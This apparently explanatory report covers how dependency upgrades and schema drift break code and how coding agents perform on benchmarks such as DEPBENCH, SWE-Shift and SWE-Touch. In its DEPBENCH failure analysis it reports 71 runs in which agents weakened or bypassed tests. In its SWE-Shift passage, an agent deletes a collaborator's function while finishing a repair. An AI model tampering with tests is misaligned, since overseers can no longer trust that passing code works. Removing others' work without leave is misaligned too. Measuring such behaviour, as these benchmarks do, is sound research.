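# How far AI coding agents can maintain code when its dependencies and data schemas change

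## How code breaks when the things it relies on change

Software maintenance is the work of keeping a program correct and running. Much of this work comes from changes outside the program rather than faults in it. Almost every program uses libraries that other people write, and many use data that other people publish. When those people change something, the program may stop, or it may keep running but give wrong answers. Programmers used to make these repairs by hand, but they now give a growing share of them to coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that reads a repository (the folder that holds a project's code and history), edits files and runs commands in a loop until it judges the task done. The software around the model, which gives it tools, instructions and limits, is called the harness. Codex and Claude Code are examples of harnesses.

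### Libraries, version numbers and update bots

A dependency is a library or service that others wrote and that a program needs to run. Programmers call the library or data source upstream and the code that relies on it downstream. A breaking change is an upstream change that makes downstream code fail or behave wrongly. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 97 studies of such changes in *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems*. They write that applications depend on dozens or hundreds of libraries, many of them indirectly. An indirect dependency is one that a program relies on through another library, and the program's developers may never have heard of it. In npm, the package registry for JavaScript, the review reports that 57.8% of damaging changes arrived through indirect dependencies.

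A project usually lists its direct dependencies in a manifest, a short file that names each library and the versions the project accepts. A second file, the lockfile, records the exact version of every dependency the installer last fetched, including indirect ones. According to npm's *package-lock.json* page, the lockfile is meant to ensure that teammates, deployments and test machines all install the same dependencies. Conventions differ on which versions a manifest allows. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025) contrasts npm projects, which by default accept any newer version that counts as compatible, with projects that use Maven, npm's Java counterpart, which fix each library at one version.

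Under the convention in SemVer's *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*, version numbers are meant to show whether an upgrade is compatible. Maintainers raise the last part of a number such as 3.1.0 (patch) for a bug fix, the middle part (minor) for a new feature that leaves existing uses intact, and the first part (major) for an incompatible change. In theory, a project that needs version 3.1.0 can accept any later version below 4.0.0. Version numbers that start with zero carry no assurance of compatibility, and *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0* advises verifying every upgrade.

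Raemaekers and colleagues, as cited in the review by Chen and colleagues, found at least one breaking change in 35.7% of minor releases and 23.8% of patch releases on Maven. Ochoa and colleagues found that the share of non-major Maven releases with breaking changes fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018. They also found that breaking changes affected only 7.9% of client projects. One reason this figure is so low is that most projects never use the part of a library that changed. Still, a developer cannot tell from the version number whether a release will break a given project.

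Many teams respond by putting off upgrades. *Who Broke Me?* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Kula and colleagues that 81.5% of the systems they studied kept outdated dependencies. Delaying leaves projects without security fixes and makes the eventual jump larger. On Maven, Jayasuriya and colleagues found that 11.58% of updates straight to the latest version broke something in the client project, compared with 4.35% of updates to the next version.

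Dependency-update bots are meant to keep the jumps between versions small. The best known is Dependabot. According to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates* page, it reads the manifest, looks for newer versions, waits three days after a release by default, and then opens a pull request, which is a proposed code change that people review before merging. Many projects also run continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests every proposed change. Dependabot's version update edits the version number. The user has to check the tests, read the release notes, rewrite any code that the new version breaks, and merge the update. In *Update from Hell*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) propose using coding agents to rewrite the broken code, and they test the agents with a benchmark called DEPBENCH.

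### Data pipelines and schemas

A data pipeline is a chain of steps that turns raw tables into the tables behind reports, dashboards and statistical models. *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which a database query turns a raw table into a second table and a Python function turns the second into a third. Each step relies on the schema of the table it reads, meaning the table's declared columns and data types. If somebody drops a column in one step, the next step loses an input. The paper attributes a large fraction of pipeline errors to changes of this sort where two steps meet.

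The two steps often belong to different teams or companies. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) describes upstream owners who add, drop or rename columns or change their data types, frequently without notice. This kind of change over time is commonly called schema drift.

### One program, four kinds of change

Suppose that a chain of shops runs this invented program every night:

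```
orders = get_table("orders")
joined = join(orders, shops, on="shop_id")
total  = sum(joined["amount"])
report(total)
```

The first line uses a library to download the day's orders from a payment company. The second joins them to the chain's list of shops by matching shop numbers, and the third adds up the amounts. Today there are four orders: 120 and 60 dollars from shop 7, 240 from shop 9, and 60 from shop 12. The correct total is 480 dollars. Shop 12 opened this week and is not on the list yet.

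The simplest upstream change is to an interface, the set of names and inputs through which a program calls a library. Suppose the maintainers of the download library rename `get_table` to `fetch_table`. After the upgrade, the program stops at its first line with an error about the missing function and produces no total. Luo and colleagues give a real case from glob, a JavaScript library that finds files by pattern. The function called `glob.sync` in version 8.1.0 was `globSync` in version 10.3.3. One downstream project had to change two lines of source code and make a matching change in a test.

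The maintainers of the join library could also keep every name the same but change what the function does. The old version kept every order, whether or not its shop was on the list, while the new version keeps only rows that have a match in both tables. Every line still runs, but the order from shop 12 drops out and the program reports 420. It is easy to rely on such a default without knowing it. In pandas, a Python library for working with tables, the merge function keeps only matching rows unless the caller specifies otherwise.

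In *Who Broke Me?*, Chen and colleagues describe a chat-bot plugin whose owners upgraded the JavaScript library lodash from 3.10.1 to 4.17.21. The plugin called the function `_.sample()` to get three random elements, but the new version ignored the requested number and returned only one. The call still ran, the plugin stored an empty list, and six tests failed with messages that didn't mention lodash. Montandon and colleagues documented a second case in the machine-learning library scikit-learn. Version 0.22 changed one default setting, which raised the accuracy of an example model from 0.05 to 0.82 with no error or warning. A user who had not read the release notes would not have known why the accuracy improved.

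Changes in behavior are probably the more common kind of breaking change, at least in JavaScript. Kong and colleagues classed 68.1% of 1,519 breaking changes in npm packages as behavioral. In an older study of Java libraries, Mostafa and colleagues found documentation for only 27.7% of the behavioral incompatibilities they detected.

The third kind of change is to the schema. If the payment company renames the column `amount` to `gross_amount`, the program stops at its third line because the old column no longer exists. If the company instead changes `shop_id` from a number to text, the join is likely to fail, since most software raises an error when a program tries to match numbers with text. Montana, Marc and colleagues (2026) describe both errors in *Not Your Usual Type(s)*, based on their experience running Bauplan, a commercial data platform. If `amount` becomes text, the program may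 also fail, but some software adds text by joining it end to end. The program would then report a total of 1206024060, which is so implausible that someone would probably notice the error.

The last kind of change is a definition change, in which a field keeps its name and type but its publisher changes what it means or how it is computed. This includes changes of methodology, such as a statistics office revising how it measures something. In the example, the payment company stops including sales tax in `amount`. With tax at 20%, the four orders arrive as 100, 50, 200 and 50, and the program reports 400. Sales appear to have fallen by a sixth, although the schema and library versions are the same as yesterday.

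A column's meaning can also change within a pipeline. In an example from Montana and colleagues that uses Titanic passenger records, two steps each produce a table with a ticket-class column called `tclass`, but one table covers only first and second class and the other covers all passengers. Joining the two tables looks correct but leaves some passengers out.

### Loud and silent failures

A loud failure produces an error, a crash or a failed test. A silent failure produces a wrong result without any error. In the invented program, the renamed function and the renamed column cause loud failures, while the new join rule and the new tax rule cause silent ones.

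Interface and schema changes tend to cause visible failures, and behavior and definition changes tend to go unnoticed, but not always. The lodash change caused a visible failure in the chat-bot plugin only because the plugin's tests covered the affected feature. Without those tests, the plugin would have kept running with no venues to vote on. In the other direction, the review by Chen and colleagues describes a Java program that uses a library constant for the maximum number of retries. The Java compiler copies the constant's value, 3, into the program. When the library's maintainers raise the constant to 5, the program keeps retrying three times until someone recompiles it, and no error appears.

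Small tests can miss a silent failure. Suppose the chain's list of shops gains a second row for shop 7 because the shop now has two managers. The join matches each of that shop's orders twice, and the total comes to 660. A test with one row per shop would still pass. *Pipeline Denotational Design* (2026) describes a fault of this kind, called a fan trap, that gets past schema validation, type checks and small unit tests and is discovered only after people downstream have used the data.

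Kothari (2026) observes in *ArrivalBench* that a crash surfaces at once, while a wrong revenue figure turns up a quarter later. Kothari tested pipelines written by eleven models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, under six kinds of problems with incoming data. The schema change was the only one that never silently produced a wrong table, because a pipeline stops when it tries to read a column that does not exist.

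*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalog of faults in systems that serve language models, notes that loud failures get repaired because monitoring catches them, while silent ones rarely appear in issue trackers and reliability figures because few teams have any way to notice them. The same presumably holds for libraries and data pipelines. Failure counts taken from error logs therefore leave out silent failures.

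### Why unchanged code still fails

Nobody at the chain of shops edited the program in any of these cases. A program's behavior depends on its own text and on everything it loads when it runs, and what it loads can change while the text stays the same. *TimeMachine-bench* (2026) tests language models on code that works with the libraries of an earlier date but fails with those of a later date. A lockfile guards against this kind of failure until someone decides to upgrade, but it doesn't protect against changes in data. When the payment company changes its table, every program that downloads the table gets the new version on its next run, whether or not the program's owner is ready.

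Constance Martineau, a product manager at Astronomer, analyzed 400 million production pipeline runs from 2025 for the Airflow Summit (2026), a conference about Apache Airflow, a widely used open-source program that schedules the steps of data pipelines. The failure rate was identical in the 24 hours before and after a deploy, meaning a release of new pipeline code. If new code were the main cause of failure, the rate ought to rise after a deploy. Martineau's explanation is that data engineers own their code, while teams who have never read it decide the schema, timing, volume and meaning of the data.

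Astronomer sells Astro, the managed Airflow service on which all of these runs took place, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. In its webinar notice, *What 400 million pipeline runs reveal about pipeline failures* (2026), Astronomer goes further than the talk, claiming that code changes showed "almost no correlation with failures at all" and that teams that add tests and CI are "looking at the wrong layer entirely". Neither announcement gives the failure rate or a breakdown of causes.

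The finding is plausible but weaker than it sounds. Teams often deploy to fix a pipeline that is already failing, which raises the failure rate before the deploy and could hide failures that other deploys introduce. Testing before release may also be why so little breaks afterwards. Equal rates before and after a deploy do not show that upstream changes are the cause, since pipelines also fail when machines run out of memory or passwords expire. And if Astronomer counts only runs that ended in an error, the night the program reported 400 instead of 480 would have counted as a success. The figure does support the claim that, on this one platform, failures do not cluster after releases of new code, so a team that watches its pipelines only after a deploy will miss many of them.

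### The steps of maintenance

Whatever the change, the work of dealing with it follows much the same course. For the tax change it would go like this:

1. Notice. Someone sees that sales fell by a sixth on a day when the shops were as busy as usual.
2. Diagnose. They trace the fall back through the join to the payment company's `amount` column, and find out what it now means.
3. Repair. They change the program so that it adds the tax back.
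4. Verify. They run the new version on a day whose true total they know.
5. Release. They merge the change and rerun the nights that went wrong.
6. Watch. For the next few weeks they compare the totals with the money that reaches the bank.

Eshun and colleagues divide the work more finely, into eight stages, including separate stages for approval and for recording what happened so that the next incident can be handled faster. They also note that the symptom usually appears several steps downstream of the cause, which slows diagnosis.

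A loud failure completes the first step, and a good error message completes part of the second. A silent failure leaves both steps undone, and a coding agent told to fix a failing test has no failing test to start from. Even the repair may depend on information that is not in the code. The program could add the tax back, but if the chain decides to report its sales without tax from now on, 400 is the right answer.

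## How an upstream change is noticed

A coding agent usually starts work when a person or another program gives it a task, so the upstream change has to be noticed first. Six kinds of signal can reveal a change, though each misses some: a bot's announcement of a new version, an error, a difference between the old and new schema, a broken data contract, a shift in the data's values, and a written notice from the publisher.

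### New versions and errors

An update bot such as Dependabot reliably detects new releases, but it relies almost entirely on the version number. It opens a pull request with a higher version number whether the release renames `get_table` or fixes a typo. It also has no versions to compare when a dataset without version numbers changes, such as the payment company's orders table.

An error is more specific because it identifies the line where the program stopped and often the missing function or column. But it appears only if the program runs against the changed dependency or schema and reaches a line it cannot execute. Many data teams rely on errors anyway. Kramer, Restat and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Next Generation Data Engineering Pipelines*, point out that pipeline schedulers raise an alert when a step crashes but do not closely monitor the data passing through it.

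Even a schema change causes an error only in some programs. Kothari attributes the errors after schema changes in *ArrivalBench* to the database engine, DuckDB, which looks up columns by name. A program that reads "the third column" would keep running and use whatever column is now third. If the payment company inserted a column of tips in front of `amount`, such a program would add up the tips instead of the amounts.

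### Comparing the old and new schema

A team can compare schemas before the pipeline runs. The simplest method treats the column names as two sets and subtracts each from the other. For the renamed column in the shop example, this gives:

```
old = {order_id, shop_id, amount}
new = {order_id, shop_id, gross_amount}

removed = old − new = {amount}
added   = new − old = {gross_amount}
```

The check then compares the data types of the columns that appear in both sets. It detects every missing column, new column and changed type, including many changes to columns that no downstream program uses.

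The comparison cannot distinguish a rename from a deletion plus an addition, because in both cases one name disappears and another appears. The payment company may have renamed `amount` to `gross_amount`, or it may have deleted `amount`, which held prices after discounts, and added `gross_amount`, which holds prices before discounts. Putting the new name into the program is the right repair for a rename, but after a deletion and an addition it makes the program run again and overstate sales without raising an error. If the company still supplies yesterday's orders, and `gross_amount` holds the same four numbers for them as `amount` did, a rename is likely but not certain, since yesterday may have been a day without discounts.

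Existing tools leave this decision to a person. Alembic's *Auto Generating Migrations* documents a Python tool that compares a database with the tables declared in a program and drafts commands to make the database match. Alembic reports a renamed column as one removal and one addition, so running the draft unedited would delete the old column with its data and create an empty one. The documentation tells users always to review the draft by hand. Datafold's *Column Remapping* describes a commercial comparison tool with the same limitation, where the developer states the rename in the message attached to the code change. This works when a team member renames the column, but an outside publisher will not write such a message. Kramer and colleagues mention language models as a possible way to resolve such cases, but their paper sets out a plan and does not test the idea.

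### Data contracts

A data contract is a machine-checkable agreement between a dataset's producer and users about its structure and meaning. It records what the downstream program needs, while schema comparison reports any change since the previous day.

Montana and colleagues write contracts as types. In programming, a type declares what kind of value a variable may hold, and a checker rejects code that breaks the declaration. Their platform, Bauplan, extends this to whole tables. In its notation, a contract for the shop example might read:

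```
class Orders(TableSchema):
    shop_id: Annotated[Int64, Required]
    amount:  Annotated[Float64, Required,
                       Doc('US dollars, including sales tax')]
```

Here `shop_id` must be a whole number, `amount` must be a decimal number, and neither may be empty. Each pipeline step declares which contracts its input and output meet.

Bauplan checks these declarations at three points. While the developer is writing Python code, an ordinary type checker can find some mismatches. Before a run starts, the platform compares each step's declared output with the input the next step requires, and compares the pipeline with the tables already in storage. During the run, it checks the real data before each step and again before saving the result. If a step declares a decimal column but produces whole numbers, the run stops before the table is saved, and an error message names the step,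 the column and both types.

In this way, a contract exposes a mismatch that would otherwise go unnoticed. If the shop's amounts arrived as text, the run would stop before the program could concatenate them. Contracts can also restrict values. In the Titanic example, a developer can declare that the ticket class must be 1 or 2. A table that includes third-class passengers then fails the contract check, even though its column name and type are correct and a join would accept it.

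A contract catches only violations of rules that someone has written in a form a machine can check. The note about sales tax above is documentation, and no checker compares it with the data. When the payment company stops including tax, `amount` is still a decimal number and never empty, so the contract check passes and the program reports 400 dollars. Outside publishers usually have not agreed to a contract, and in that case the downstream team can only check the data when it arrives. Montana and colleagues do not report how many failures their contracts have caught, and the new version was in beta when they described it.

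### Shifts in the values

An upstream change may show in the data's values even when the schema stays the same. Kramer and colleagues describe a laboratory that records where people look on a screen. When the laboratory replaces the screen, the typical horizontal position rises from about 300 to about 1,400, but the column keeps its name and type. They propose storing a profile of each batch of data, with figures such as the minimum, the average, the number of missing values and the share of each category, and comparing it with earlier profiles.

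A common way to compare shares is the population stability index. The user sorts the rows into categories, or into ranges if the values are numbers, and computes

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

where Σ means the sum over all categories and ln is the natural logarithm. A category whose share has not changed contributes zero. Any other category contributes a positive amount, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a rise in one category cannot cancel a fall in another.

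Suppose the payment company also records how each customer paid, and the shares of the three payment methods change from 50, 30 and 20 percent to 40, 30 and 30 percent.

| Payment method | Old share | New share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.40 / 0.50) = 0.022 |
| Bank transfer | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Voucher | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.041 |
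| Total | | | 0.063 |

A common rule is to investigate only when the index reaches 0.1. This change scores about 0.06, so it raises no alarm even though a tenth of the rows have changed category. If they changed because the company now files gift cards under vouchers, every report on card payments understates them by a fifth.

The index can miss a change completely if the ranges are wide. With ranges of under 100 dollars, 100 to 199, and 200 or more, the shop's four orders split 50, 25 and 25 percent before the tax change. Afterwards the orders are 100, 50, 200 and 50 dollars, which gives the same shares, so the index is zero even though the average order has fallen from 120 to 100 dollars. A profile therefore needs more than one statistic. The formula also fails for a new category, because it divides by an old share of zero. Users then have to replace the zero with a small number, and the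 result depends on which one they choose.

Lowering the alarm threshold would catch more changes but also produce more false alarms, because sales shift with holidays and the weather too. An alarm doesn't identify the cause either. Kramer and colleagues note that the same shift in gaze positions could come from new settings, a different eye tracker or a different way of measuring where a gaze rests.

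### Notices, and datasets that come without them

Only a written notice is likely to give the reason for a change. A publisher might explain in its release notes that `amount` excludes sales tax from the first of March, which nobody could tell from the orders table alone. But the publisher has to write the notice, and someone downstream has to read it and connect it with the right program. Publishers often leave changes out of their notices, as Mostafa and colleagues found for Java libraries.

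Many public datasets have no changelog. The Library Innovation Lab at Harvard Law School Library is building Binoc, a tool that writes one by comparing copies of a dataset downloaded at different times. The user supplies the copies, and Binoc opens any archives and lists added and deleted files, changed rows and altered schemas. It separates clerical changes from substantive ones using rules the user can set.

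In an example from the documentation for the Library Innovation Lab's *Binoc*, the tool compares two quarterly releases that contain a table of agencies and a small database. It reports that the table's columns have been reordered and classifies this change as clerical. The standard version cannot read the database's file format, so it reports only that the content has changed. With a plugin installed, Binoc reports that a table of allocations in the database has grown from 84 to 87 rows.

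Whether a change is clerical depends on the program that uses the data. A program that reads columns by position, for example, would read the wrong data if the column order changed. These changelogs also require someone to have kept the old copy of the data. Binoc can show that past figures have changed, but not whether the cause was a corrected mistake or a new method of calculation. The Library Innovation Lab plans to add automatic monitoring of outside sources for signs of changes, from news sites to the United States Code. It has also run a first trial in which ten information professionals and ChatGPT judged the risks to federal datasets, but its announcement doesn't include scores.

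### How well agents notice changes

Most code repair benchmarks don't test whether an agent notices an upstream change. In DEPBENCH, for example, the agent is instructed to upgrade, and in TimeMachine-bench it starts from code that already fails. A high score on such a benchmark is no evidence that the agent would have noticed the change by itself.

How well an agent repairs stale instructions depends heavily on what it knows about the change. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studied skills, which are written instructions that an agent follows for a recurring job such as deploying a service. A skill goes stale when a package, web address or setting that it mentions changes. When told only that a skill was stale, the model repaired 2 of 20. It repaired 12 of 20 when given a plain description of the change, and 25 of 32 when the stale passage was marked and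 the details were supplied.

Their detector, SkillGuard, uses a language model to list the outside things a skill mentions and decide which ones the procedure really depends on. In the main test, the researchers supplied the old and new value of each change, and SkillGuard had to match them to the skill. This measures matching more than unprompted noticing. Across five models, SkillGuard raised no false alarms. It found 76% of the changes with Qwen3.6-Plus, the best of them, and 24% with Qwen3-235B-A22B, the worst. The results for Qwen3.6-Plus by type of change come from only 42 cases:

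| Type of change | Cases | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | 4 | 100% |
| Version number | 4 | 100% |
| Move to a new interface | 6 | 83% |
| Dependency update | 5 | 80% |
| Configuration | 9 | 67% |
| Deprecation (a feature due for removal) | 6 | 67% |
| Authentication | 3 | 67% |
| Schema | 5 | 60% |

The order is plausible because a version number is easy to find in a document, while Fan and colleagues note that facts about schemas often sit in running prose or sample output. But the 60% is three cases out of five, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23% to 88%, so the table can't establish that schema changes are harder to detect than version changes.

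Fan and colleagues also ran SkillGuard on 49 real skills without a list of changes, so it had to check package registries and web addresses itself. It found 12 of the 22 skills that had gone stale, and flagged two more that reviewers later judged to be stale. Simpler methods did worse on the known changes. A Dependabot-style scan found 11% of them. Testing every address and version number, without first checking whether the skill depended on it, found 30% and had a false-alarm rate of 40%. SkillGuard's live check works best where it can query a public source, so it is less suited to changes in what a column means, which no registry records.

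*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) comes closer to testing unprompted noticing. In it, Claude models audited one repository's rules for coding agents, looking for statements that were no longer true. The repository contained 47 of them. On average, a single audit by Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 49.6%, compared with 41.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 26.2% for Claude Haiku 5.5. All nine audits missed the same 12 statements, and together they raised only eight false alarms. Opus 5.5 caught 83.3% of deliberately planted errors and Sonnet 5.5 caught 80.0%, so benchmarks built from planted changes may overstate how much agents notice in practice.

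The location of the evidence probably mattered too. Together, the nine audits found 30 of the 37 statements that contradicted another current file, but only two of the five that the author could check only against the project's history. Evidence of an upstream change is often outside the repository altogether.

### Changes that arrive while the agent is working

A change may also happen after an agent has read the old state. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds 120 such changes, ten in each of 12 families, to existing repair tasks. The agent works normally up to one of nine points, where the researchers save its conversation, files and tools. They then run the agent twice from that state, once with no change and once with a change that matters to the task. The agent may learn of the change from a message, a difference in the files, a tool's response or a query of its own. To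 succeed, it must finish the task under the new conditions and preserve other people's valid work.

All 17 systems did worse after a change. These are the four strongest and the best of the open-weight models:

| System | Success without a change | Success with a change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.35% | 24.79% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.01% | 18.33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.76% | 16.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.22% | 12.56% |
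| Kimi-K3 | 31.41% | 12.09% |

The drop varied greatly by type of change. Huang and colleagues count a pair of runs as a success if the agent succeeds both with and without the change, or had already finished before it. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.3% when an indirect dependency changed. Every system scored zero when a tool, login, schema or protocol changed so that earlier calls no longer worked, and when a result it was relying on had gone out of date. Those zeros may partly reflect hard tasks. Huang and colleagues publish four GPT-5.6 Sol cases from these two types of change, and the agent also failed all four without the change. Some scenarios also gave the agent no command for running tests.

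*SWE-Shift* measures noticing a change and adapting to it together, but individual cases show the difference. In one, a new requirement became available during a repair to SymPy, a mathematics library, and GPT-5.6 Sol finished without asking for the current requirements. In another, during a repair to Django, a web framework, a collaborator added a function that controls when certain operations may cancel out. GPT-5.6 Sol found the function and used it, then deleted it while finishing the repair. All 39 original tests passed.

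Another experiment suggests that a notice alone would not close the gap. For five systems, including MiniMax-M2.7 and Qwen3.8-27B, the researchers first added an explicit notice of the change, then a fresh reading of the current state, and finally removed the conversation from before the change. Together these steps raised paired success by 6 to 9 points, but no system exceeded 17.54%. Removing the old conversation gave the largest gain in four of the five systems, so outdated information in the conversation may do more harm than the lack of a notice.

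Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Touch*, tested a narrower case, in which a simulated user edits the code that the agent is working on. Each edit looks reasonable but conflicts with the task. The researchers checked that each edit makes even a known correct repair fail, and inserted it, with a message from the user, when the agent reached the relevant code. Across nine models and 200 tasks, the success rate fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points. GPT 5.5 lost 1.3 points, Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8 and Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. Helpful edits made almost no difference in the seven models tested with them, so the interruption itself did not cause the drop.

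Tan and colleagues also tested four models on the conflicting edits without announcing them. Scores fell by 1.0 point for GPT 5.5, 2.5 for Qwen 3.7 Max, 4.0 for GLM 5.1 and 9.5 for MiniMax M2.7. Announcing the edits helped only GLM 5.1, and the other three did slightly worse. In 63.3% of the failures the researchers audited, the agent had left the conflicting code in place. The figure was 17.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, which more often replaced the code incorrectly.

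These results apply only partly to upstream changes. The edit in *SWE-Touch* is a mistake that the agent has to overrule, but when a library or data source changes, the agent usually has to accept the change and rewrite the code that depended on the old version.

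## Repairing code after a library upgrade

When a team decides to upgrade a library, the agent no longer has to notice the change, because the task names the library and the new version. It still has to find the downstream code that relied on the old version, work out what that code should do now, and rewrite it.

The easiest repairs start from a compile error. In languages such as Java, the compiler, which translates source code before it runs, rejects a call to a function that does not exist and reports its line number. *BUMP* (Reyes, Gamage and colleagues, 2024) collects 571 upgrades that broke real Java projects. Each case contains two states of a project that differ in one version number. The first builds and passes its tests, and the second fails.

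*Byam* (Reyes, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on 103 such upgrades. Each model received a broken file and the error message and returned a rewritten file, so it was not working as an agent. In the best setup, it also received the faulty line and a list of differences between the library's old and new interfaces. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, fixing 78% of the compile errors but only 27% of the builds. The build figure is lower because one remaining error is enough to stop a build. If the model fixed each error independently with a probability of 0.78, a project with five errors would build 0.78⁵ ≈ 29% of the time.

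Writing new code for a particular library version is a related problem. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 328 short Python problems, each specifying a version. The leading models of mid-2025 solved 48% to 51% of them at the first attempt. Most of these models had probably seen several versions of each library in training and had to pick the right one. Showing GPT-4.1 the error from a failed test raised its score from 48.5% to 63.4%. Upgrades can be harder because the new version may be more recent than the model's training data, and the old calls may be scattered over many files.

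### How DEPBENCH selects its tasks

DEPBENCH, a benchmark by Luo and colleagues, tests coding agents on whole projects. The researchers started with 4,660 pull requests that update bots had opened in more than 400 GitHub repositories. They kept only merged upgrades that required source code changes beyond the new version number and that they could reproduce in a fixed environment. This left 203 tasks: 68 for npm, 65 for Maven, 40 for Go, 20 for Rust and 10 for Python.

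To check each candidate, the researchers split the pull request into three parts: the version change, the developers' source repair and the developers' revised tests. The tests must pass only when the version change and the repair are both in place. Let P be the original project, V the version change, R the repair, and T(…) the result of running the revised tests. The requirement then comes to four conditions:

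| In symbols | In words | What the condition rules out |
|---|---|---|
| T(P) = fail | The tests fail on the untouched project | Tasks an agent could pass by doing nothing |
| T(P + V) = fail | They fail if only the version changes | Routine updates that a bot can finish alone |
| T(P + R) = fail | They fail if only the source code changes | Source changes unrelated to the upgrade |
| T(P + V + R) = pass | They pass with both changes | Broken tests and tasks without a known solution |

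The renamed function in the shop example would meet all four conditions. Upgrading only the library leaves the code calling `get_table`, which no longer exists. Editing only the code makes it call `fetch_table`, which the old version doesn't have. The untouched project fails if the revised tests already expect the new name.

The agent receives neither the repair nor the revised tests. The revised tests are held-out tests, used only to grade the agent's work. The researchers also remove the project's later history and restrict access to the published solution. The agent can still download packages and read the library's documentation.

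### Results by model and harness

The best configuration, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in GitHub's Copilot CLI harness, completed 100 of the 203 tasks (49.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 42.5% to 56.1%). None of the ten configurations completed the hardest 65 tasks. The numbers of completed tasks were:

| Harness | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot CLI | 100 | 88 | 57 |
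| Codex | 99 | not tested | not tested |
| OpenCode | 81 | 79 | 53 |
| Claude Code | 70 | 84 | 57 |

The choice of harness changed GPT-5.5's score by 30 tasks, or 14.8 percentage points, so a score reported without the harness could mean 34% or 49%. The harness mattered much less for the other models, with a spread of nine tasks for Claude Opus 4.8 and four for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Changing the model inside Copilot CLI made a difference of 43 tasks.

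Part of the spread between harnesses seems to come from problems carrying out the work rather than from misunderstanding the upgrade. Among the failed GPT-5.5 runs, 38 in Claude Code involved a failed installation or build, compared with nine in Copilot CLI. In OpenCode, 36 ran out of time, compared with ten in Copilot CLI, and 24 never attempted the upgrade, compared with one. Claude Code was the only harness in which Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5, possibly because Anthropic develops that harness and model together.

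Results also varied by language. GPT-5.5 in Codex completed 40 of the 65 Maven tasks but only 26 of the 68 npm tasks. Java's compiler reports many mismatches that JavaScript lets through, which may explain some of the difference. It can't be the whole explanation, because Go and Rust also have strict compilers, and the same configuration completed half of the Go tasks and 8 of the 20 Rust tasks.

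The agents investigated mostly by reading the installed library's code and running tests. With GPT-5.5, they inspected the library in 151 to 178 of the 203 runs, depending on the harness. They read documentation less often, and reading it more often was not associated with more success. Copilot CLI looked up documentation in 18 runs and Codex in 97, but their scores differed by only one task. Gemini 3.5 Flash in Claude Code looked up documentation in 120 runs and completed 57 tasks.

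Cheaper models investigate much less. In *Who Broke Me?*, Chen and colleagues tested two low-priced open models on 100 upgrades that changed a library's behavior but not its interface. Qwen3-coder consulted neither the upgraded library's code nor its documentation in 61% of runs, and GLM-4.5-Air consulted neither in 83%. They instead worked from the error message and tried edits until one passed.

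### Why repairs fail

Luo and colleagues used two newer models, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to label all 1,262 failed runs, and a third, GPT-6 Astra, to settle disagreements. A run could receive several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Label | Meaning | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete migration | Some code or generated files still follow the old version | 460 | 36.5% |
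| Wrong output | The adapted code runs but gives the wrong result | 397 | 31.5% |
| Wrong diagnosis | The agent based its repair on the wrong cause | 361 | 28.6% |
| Failed installation or build | The new version or its tools did not install | 215 | 17.0% |
| Timeout | The run reached its time limit | 187 | 14.8% |
| No upgrade attempted | The old version stayed in place | 154 | 12.2% |
| Environment failure | A login, service or test runner failed | 74 | 5.9% |
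| Test tampering | The agent weakened or bypassed tests | 71 | 5.6% |

These shares are approximate. The first two models agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and models can make the same mistakes.

Wrong output is the most worrying label, because these 397 errors would have been silent in a project without tests for the affected behavior.

Agents could not raise their scores by tampering with tests, because the grader used its own copy. Most projects have no such copy, and an agent with permission to edit the repository can usually edit its tests. The count of 71 includes only cases found among failed runs.

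Chen and colleagues' results suggest that diagnosis matters more. In 67% of qwen3-coder's failed runs and 69% of GLM-4.5-Air's, the agent never identified the library function whose behavior had changed. Their cases were harder to diagnose, because the study excluded upgrades where the error message pointed to the line that needed editing, and the models were weaker. Runs that never identified the function still passed the tests 33% of the time with qwen3-coder and 44% with GLM-4.5-Air, so identifying it was not strictly necessary.

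The hardest tasks in DEPBENCH tended to need several kinds of changes at once. Every GPT-5.5 configuration failed on the same 29 of the 55 tasks where the developers had combined different kinds of test changes, and on the same eight of the 47 tasks where they had changed only test data or setup.

### A type change carried part of the way

One DEPBENCH task upgrades the library that Go programs use to communicate with GitLab, a code-hosting service. In version 1.0, the library's maintainers changed the type of IDs from `int` to `int64`. GitLab's commit history marks the release as breaking and includes an upgrade guide.

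Go treats `int` and `int64` as different types even on machines where both hold the same range of numbers. A program has to convert explicitly between them, and a list of one type never equals a list of the other. The downstream project passed these numbers through several functions, and its developers changed the type in all of them. These are two of the functions after their repair:

```
GetPipeline(repo string, pipelineID int64)
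listProjectMergeRequests(...) []int64
```

GPT-5.5 attempted the task in both Codex and Copilot CLI. Both agents changed the code that talks directly to GitLab, but left the second function converting the numbers back and returning a list of `int`. A held-out test then failed with a message equivalent to this:

```
expected: []int64{1}
actual:   []int{1}
```

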